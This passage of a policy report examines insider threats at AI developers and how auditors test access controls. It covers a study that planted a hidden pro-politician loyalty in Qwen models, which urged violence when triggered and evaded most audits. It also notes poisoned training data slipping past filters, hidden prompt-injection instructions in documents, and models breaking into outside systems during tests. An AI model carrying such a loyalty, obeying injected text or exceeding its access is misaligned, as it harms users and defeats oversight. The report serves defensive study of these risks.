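Most known insider cases at AI developers involve taking information rather than altering models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job with one Chinese company and founding another. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

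In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge still called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". On 1 September Ding received a sentence of 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

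Ding's defence argued that a wide range of Google staff and contractors could access much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as an excuse. But if the claim is true, it is a serious criticism of Google's access rules, because each additional person with access could also have stolen the material.

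Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting the new company, an intern used Ding's Google identity card several times to make it look as if Ding were at the office. Comparing card entries with the locations of Ding's logins might have exposed this.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue for stricter vetting of staff with access to sensitive AI systems. They describe the thefts as being for China's benefit, which was the jury's finding when they wrote. They propose adapting government security clearances, which examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, social media and any criminal record. A check at hiring would probably not have caught Ding, who began talks with the Chinese company about three years after joining Google. The repeated checks they also recommend would have had a better chance.

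Insiders can spy without using computer permissions. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room that the engineer had no authority to enter. The company said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The engineer later pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

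### Fewer people with access to the weights

RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers should make it a priority to reduce the number of people with access to model weights. The report defined five security levels according to the strength of the attacker a developer could withstand.

Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, estimate that a developer could reach level 3, which is meant to withstand moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two to three years. They estimate that level 5, which is meant to withstand nation states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need government help. Researchers are still working out what level 5 should require.

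Since 2024, hardware has become a larger part of plans to limit insiders' access. Confidential computing keeps a model's weights sealed inside a processor even while the model is running, so the machine's administrators cannot read them. According to Gekker and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies this technique for the highest-risk models, and Anthropic has published a joint white paper on using it to run models. They say efforts so far have focused mainly on running models, and secure training is less developed. People who work on training usually need broader access than people who run models for customers.

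Giving fewer people access to a model's weights makes theft of the weights less likely, but it would not have protected Google's chip designs. It also does little against an employee who adds poisoned examples to training data, because that person doesn't need access to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that RAND's framework covers secrecy and that no equivalent exists for tampering.

The harm from restricting insiders falls mainly on research. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can create single points of failure, slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the design of data filters among separate teams so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system, but they acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few researchers who do.

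Government vetting could concentrate power in the government instead, because officials who decide who may work on frontier models gain influence over the developer. One of the coup routes starts with a head of state. Some of the proposal's backers also have a commercial interest in tighter security. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work at Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and that RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for this reason.

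### Approval by two people

Banerjee and Aarne would require more than one person to approve deploying a model, changing its training data or updating the filters that screen the data. The developer would also record who approved each deployment, what tests it had passed and how the model was supposed to behave. An enforced rule requiring more than one person's approval would have blocked the edit that someone made alone to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

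When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had expanded two-person authorisation for access to model weights. This protects against theft by one person acting alone, but the announcement does not show that two people must approve every change to the training data.

The protection from requiring two approvals depends on the approvers being independent. Suppose five people can approve a change, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to sabotage the model. If one approval is enough, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 5 per cent. If two are needed, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.1 per cent. But if one of the five is the boss of the other four, and they sign whatever the boss gives them, the chance is at least the boss's own 1 per cent, ten times as high. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring one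 of the approvals to come from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

Approvers also have to understand what they are approving. An engineer can review a change to a system prompt by reading it, but nobody can find a hidden loyalty by reading a model's billions of weights. In practice the second person approves the record of how the model was trained, so the approval is unreliable if that record is inaccurate or incomplete. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot of the model at each training step, but expect this to take an impractical amount of storage. Repeating a training run to check it is also difficult, because two runs do not normally produce identical models.

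Many of these measures have been described as significant "productivity taxes", and they would most slow down researchers who change training data many times a day. A developer might reasonably apply the rule only to data that goes into a model it intends to release or use widely inside the company.

### Published rules that also bind executives

Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to make their systems follow those rules whoever gives the order. The rules address open loyalty, where the chief executive tells the company's AI agents to do something illegitimate. A human workforce might refuse such an order, and the rules would require the AI systems to refuse it too.

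Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also trains models for specialised uses. The rule would do little to restrain an insider if it left out the models that insider was most likely to use.

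The people the rule is supposed to bind also control the document that states it and the model's training. Publishing the document helps because outsiders can see if the company removes the rule, but they cannot see whether the company trained the model to follow it. Someone who planted a secret loyalty in the model would have good reason to leave the published text unchanged.

A strict rule also has drawbacks, because the model has to judge whether an order is legitimate and may refuse lawful ones. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic suggests a further risk for developers that sell to governments, since the majority accepted that training a model to refuse tasks could count as manipulating it. A company could lose defence business because of refusals meant to stop a government from misusing its model.

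### Independent checks for hidden loyalties

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty by questioning a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model family, to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, including by violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger.

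The auditors tried five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer for it. In more than 3,000 replies from seven versions of the model, they found nothing when they did not know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When they did know the politician, their best result was 17 per cent, from direct questioning of one model. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without knowing the politician.

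The models were fairly small and had a narrow loyalty, so the results do not show that every audit would fail. Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings may do better. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier study in which this kind of examination uncovered hidden objectives that direct questioning never revealed.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate random samples of 100 conversations from the training data, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only one in 32, though less precisely as the share fell. A sample of 100 contains about three poisoned examples at that share, but would almost certainly contain none at three in a million, the share in Banerjee and Aarne's filter example. In Phantom Transfer, an attack Banerjee and Aarne also describe, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even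 after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

No frontier developer appears to have published the results of an outside check of its training data for planted loyalties. Companies have commercial reasons to resist one, since their data and filtering methods are among their most valuable secrets. An attacker who learned how the filters worked could also design data to pass them. An auditor who examines the weights as well adds to the number of people with access to them, which RAND wanted developers to reduce. The developer could keep the auditor on its premises and log every query, but the auditor would then depend on the company's executives for evidence of whether those executives had tampered with the model.

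## What the rules require and how auditors test access

Auditors routinely check who can log in to a computer system and what they can change there, but nobody has a settled method for auditing a model for hidden loyalties. Several new rules on AI depend on access checks. The EU AI Act, NIST's catalogue of controls, an Illinois law and a White House agreement with six AI companies all relate to access. They call for different evidence, and many of their requirements have not yet taken effect.

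### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists deciding who qualifies for public benefits as a high-risk use, so the Act would cover the assistant in the invented benefits office if the office were in the EU.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installed its assistant in early 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore run it for more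 than three years before the duties applied.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system and notice a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider (the Act's word for the supplier) did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The article does not specifically mention changes made by administrators. If an administrator told the assistant to discourage appeals, the edit might count as a substantial modification, but a smaller change of wording probably would not. A log of every draft decision might satisfy the article even if it did not record who had edited the prompt.

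The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 14, on human oversight, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. This separates duties among people who use the system's output, but the Act has no two-person rule for changing the system itself. Article 14 also requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them.

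Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be secure. *Recital 76*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains this requirement as protection against "malicious third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its behavior. That description covers the applicant who hides an instruction in a bank statement, but not an administrator who rewrites the prompt with a valid login. A provider may still have to consider insiders under the Act's separate duty to manage risks.

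The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months. If the supplier hosts the system and holds the logs, the operator needs a contract that lets it see them.

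Six months would have been too short for some of the cases in earlier sections. Mountain View's police discovered the nationwide setting on their licence plate camera about 14 months after it was switched off. By then, a log kept for six months would no longer have included any searches made while the setting was on.

These duties are easy to meet on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many medium-sized companies also have a log retention policy but cannot show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

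The amending regulation also lets inspectors from the EU's AI Office enter offices, copy records and ask staff to explain them. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Grok on X would probably be covered. In 2025, by contrast, outsiders had to rely on xAI's own account of what had happened. But the AI Office enforces only the AI Act, and an unreviewed edit to a chatbot's prompt may not breach it.

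### NIST's account controls

US federal agencies must apply NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their systems, and many other organisations adopt it voluntarily. Three of its controls cover most of what an access audit tests:

- AC-2, account management, requires an organisation to define which types of account it allows, approve each new one, monitor their use, review them at set intervals, and close them when people leave or no longer need them.
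- AC-5, separation of duties, requires it to write down which duties different people must hold, and to set permissions accordingly.
- AC-6 requires it to apply least privilege, with optional additions such as reviewing privileges regularly and logging the use of privileged functions.

NIST leaves blanks in these controls for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts. The auditor tests the organisation against the values it chose. An organisation that chose a yearly review can pass, even if its staff change so quickly that it needs a monthly one.

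The catalogue covers configuration changes under separate controls, so an auditor who tests only the three access controls could miss an unapproved prompt edit by someone entitled to log in. NIST's planned adaptations for AI should eventually help auditors decide what counts as configuration in a system whose instructions are ordinary text.

### Outside audits in Illinois

On 7 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The audit rule in the law, SB 315, applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start in 2028. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million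 for later ones.

Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights "against unauthorized modification or transfer". This requirement covers an engineer who steals or tampers with a model before release, but it does not clearly cover a change to the system prompt of a model already in public use, as happened with Grok.

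The auditor checks the developer's compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Since the developer writes the framework, a vague one may make the audit easier to pass.

The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and a quarterly summary to officers and directors. An engineer who saw a colleague skip a review could use the channel, although the summary would go to the executives whom a complaint might concern. Staff can also call a hotline run by the attorney general.

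### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 starts sooner but is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures. Each company is to put controls on its models during training and deployment, set up a team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor to check them too, and have an independent board committee read the findings and make sure problems get fixed.

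The companies agreed dates on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

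The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. Companies need not publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If an auditor found that the chief executive could bypass every approval, the auditor could tell the board committee, but customers and regulators might never find out.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement describing controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The statement followed a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. The quoted aim does not cover which employees can change the models. The January standards could add controls on staff, and auditors already have a procedure for testing such controls.

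### An access audit of the benefits office

Suppose that an auditor visits the invented benefits office a year after it cut its administrators to three. The audit has six steps.

1. List every account. The auditor exports the accounts from the login system, the assistant and the knowledge base. Asking the three administrators for a list would miss any account they had forgotten or wanted to hide. The export shows 231 accounts.
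2. Match the accounts to staff records, which the personnel department keeps and the administrators cannot edit. The three administrators and two hundred caseworkers all appear. That leaves 28 accounts with no current employee behind them: 12 belong to people who have left, 6 are shared logins for training, and 10 belong to software.
3. Test the leavers. The auditor takes the personnel department's list of everyone who left during the year and looks up each person's accounts. If someone's last login came after their last day, the office has a possible intrusion to investigate. The auditor does the same for people who changed jobs, since they often keep their old permissions.
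4. Look for conflicting roles. The auditor writes down the pairs of permissions that nobody should hold together, such as writing and approving a prompt change. The search has to include permissions that people inherit from junior roles, and has to treat two accounts belonging to one person as one. Here it turns up a conflict at once, because the three administrators who grant access also manage the logs.
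5. Trace changes to approvals. The auditor picks a sample of changes from the live system's history and looks for the approval behind each. A valid approval comes from a different person, predates the change and covers the same text.
6. Check who can edit the log. The auditor lists every account that can delete or alter entries, and asks an administrator to try deleting a test entry. If the attempt works, the log proves little about that administrator. A copy that the system sends straight to another department would fix this.

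The direction of the fifth step matters because an auditor who started from the approvals and checked that each one led to a change would miss any change that nobody approved. The person who got round xAI's review in May 2025, for example, presumably left no approval on file.

### Design, operation and SOC 2 reports

Auditors test a control's design effectiveness, meaning whether it would prevent or catch the problem if people followed it. They also test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people did follow it throughout the audit period.

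If a rule requires two people to approve every prompt change, an auditor can test its design by reading the rule, watching one change go through, and asking someone to try releasing a change without approval. If the system accepts the unapproved change, the design depends entirely on staff obeying the rule. Testing whether the rule works in practice takes longer, because the auditor needs evidence from many changes over many months.

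A control can fail on design or operation alone. Office staff might ignore a well-designed approval rule at busy times, or they might perfectly follow a rule that lets the same person write and approve a change. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that the processes work as intended, which is close to the move from testing design to testing operation.

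Customers of a software supplier usually see this distinction in a SOC 2 report. Accounting firms carry out SOC 2 examinations under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a supplier's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions, which makes it the better report for an operator to request when choosing an AI supplier.

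Even a clean Type 2 report covers only what the supplier put into its scope. The supplier writes the description of its system and selects the controls meant to meet the criteria. Security is always included, but the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. If the description treats software releases as changes but leaves out system prompts and model updates, the auditor may never test those. Many reports also exclude subcontractors, which can leave out places like the vendor environment through which outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview.

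SOC 2 reports usually list controls that the customer has to operate itself, such as closing accounts when its staff leave. A benefits office that files the report without reading that list may assume that the supplier operates these controls, when nobody does.

### What a sample can show

Auditors rarely check every item by hand. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all changes lack approval, and the auditor picks *n* changes at random from a large number. The chance that every one of them is properly approved is

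*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

If 5 per cent of changes lack approval and the auditor samples 59, this is 0.95 to the power 59, or 0.0485. A clean sample would be a surprise, with a chance of less than one in twenty. An auditor who finds no faults in 59 items can therefore have 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 5 per cent. Lower rates take much larger samples:

| Fault rate to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence | Items needed, all without fault |
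|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The calculation holds only if the auditor chooses at random. If the office picks the 59 changes itself, a clean result means very little.

A failure rate below 5 per cent can still mean almost 500 unapproved changes a year in a system with 10,000 changes. Sampling works well when a control fails often. If staff skip approval for one change in five, a sample of 25 will include at least one of those changes more than 99 per cent of the time.

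A deliberate insider may need only one unapproved change. Suppose the office made 400 changes in the year, one of them without approval, and the auditor samples 25. The sample has a 6.25 per cent chance (25/400) of including the unapproved change. The auditor would need to check 380 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Even with eight unapproved changes, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 59 per cent of the time.

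Having a program check every change is a better way to catch rare events. Each day, the program compares the live system's history with the approvals and reports any change without a match. Both records are already digital, so checking all 400 changes takes little more work than checking 25. The daily check also finds an unmatched change within a day, while a yearly audit might find it months later.

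Such a program can confirm that an approval exists but not that the approver read the change, so the auditor should still sample some approvals and ask the approvers what they checked. It also can match only changes that appear in the history. In July 2025 a code update brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt, and a history of edits to the prompt file might not have included that change.

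### Accounts that belong to software

In the benefits office's audit, ten accounts belonged to software, including the assistant's service account, which can read every case file in the region. Many access reviews would skip all ten, because the usual review has each manager confirm which of their staff still need access. A program has no manager and never appears on a list of departing staff.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) cite estimates that machine identities, meaning the service accounts, AI agents and access tokens that programs use to log in, outnumber human accounts by more than 80 to 1. They argue that organisations built their identity rules for people, and that most cannot answer basic questions about their AI systems, such as what those systems can access and who is responsible when they cause harm.

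Reviews probably leave these accounts out because there are so many. At 80 to 1, an organisation with 1,000 staff would have 80,000 software accounts, and reviewing each for one minute would take more than 1,300 hours. The workload also makes it tempting to approve them in bulk.

Some of Kurtz and Krawiecka's evidence is weaker. They blame "a single ungoverned automated agent" for losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. Customers had knowingly given the company the access that the update used, so a review of accounts would have found nothing wrong. The outage is better evidence for another route this report covers, the supplier's updates.

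NIST's account control already lists service accounts among the types an organisation should manage, so their omission from reviews comes mostly from how organisations carry the reviews out. The auditor can ask for each software account's named owner, its purpose, what it can reach, and what it used in recent months. If the benefits office's assistant could read the whole region's files but normally opened only those of a few districts, the last two answers would differ sharply, and the office could reduce the assistant's access.

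Kurtz and Krawiecka favour granting programs access for one task at a time and withdrawing it automatically afterwards. That would leave far fewer standing permissions to review. The auditor would then need to test the rule that grants access, because a rule that approves every request would leave the software with as much access as before. They also report that NIST's cybersecurity centre started a project in 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

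### False reasons and outside text

Auditors compare records with one another, so they have trouble spotting a false record that looks like a true one. Police officers who used Flock's licence plate network to follow former partners entered ordinary-sounding reasons for their searches, and an auditor who checked that every search had a reason would have passed those searches.

To test whether a stated reason for access is true, the auditor needs a second record that the person under review did not write. For a search of a benefits file, this could be the list of cases assigned to the caseworker or the applicant's appointment record. The auditor can then look for caseworkers who repeatedly opened files that the second record doesn't link to them. Some will have an innocent explanation, such as covering for a sick colleague, so the results give the auditor reasons to ask questions but don't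 prove misconduct.

Attacks through text from outsiders are even harder for an access audit to detect, because they involve no administrative account. When an applicant's bank statement contains a hidden instruction, an auditor following the six steps finds no new login, no conflicting role and no change without approval. The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's recovery tool would have looked much the same to an auditor, since the attackers asked the tool for password reset links.

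The auditor also has to test the assistant's behaviour. In the benefits office, the auditor could ask the assistant a fixed set of questions each week and compare its answers with the regulations, which would expose the wrong deadline in the knowledge base. The auditor could also submit test documents with hidden instructions, or use a caseworker's login to ask for a neighbour's file. Before each test, the office should write down what the assistant ought to do.

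Behavioural tests have the same sampling problem. If a hidden instruction works once in 200 attempts, 59 tests will miss it about 74 per cent of the time, and a wording the auditor did not try may work far more often. A fixed check outside the model, such as comparing the caseworker's access rights with the file they request, needs fewer tests.

### Evidence for regulators in confidence

AI companies use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what developers should tell regulators about that period. It is meant to fit California's SB 53, New York's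 RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The two state laws require developers to have a plan for the risks of internal use but set no minimum standard for that plan.

The guide covers harm from the model acting by itself and harm from insiders. For each, the developer should present evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For insiders, evidence on means would show how much more harm someone could do with the internal model than with public ones. Evidence on motive includes background checks, past breaches of security rules and the number of staff the company has flagged as a concern.

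The section on opportunity comes closest to an access audit. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report:

- the rules for who may query a model, train it further or reach its weights, with approximate head counts for each, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable;
- the number of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters;
- whether the company logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual patterns;
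- which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval;
- the results of tests in which someone plays a malicious insider, including one with help from a foreign intelligence service;
- any security breaches and how the company responded.

They recommend sending this material to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring could show an insider how to avoid it. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. But outside researchers, customers and staff could not then check the claims. A company could publish some of this material with little risk, such as whether any one person can approve their own access to the weights.

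A regulator should also ask how many people can read the training records and logs, because limiting access to a few people can leave fewer who might notice tampering.

Delaney and colleagues also propose that developers send an update at least every three months. If a more capable model or a serious incident undermined a developer's earlier argument that internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to send a new one. Updating a system prompt would not by itself trigger a new report. This exemption is reasonable for a company that edits its prompts daily, but Grok's prompt changes show how much one edit can do, and a developer could wait up to three months to report one.

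The guide quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the company's security standard could withstand at the time. The guide also advises that developers should test their controls by attacking them, and that a breach should lower confidence in any control that had looked adequate on paper.

Delaney and colleagues accept that these reports are useful only if regulators can assess them. A regulator told that 40 people can access a model's weights cannot tell from that figure whether the company counted contractors, shared logins and software accounts. To find out, someone would have to export the accounts from the company's systems and match them to its staff records, as the auditor did in the benefits office.
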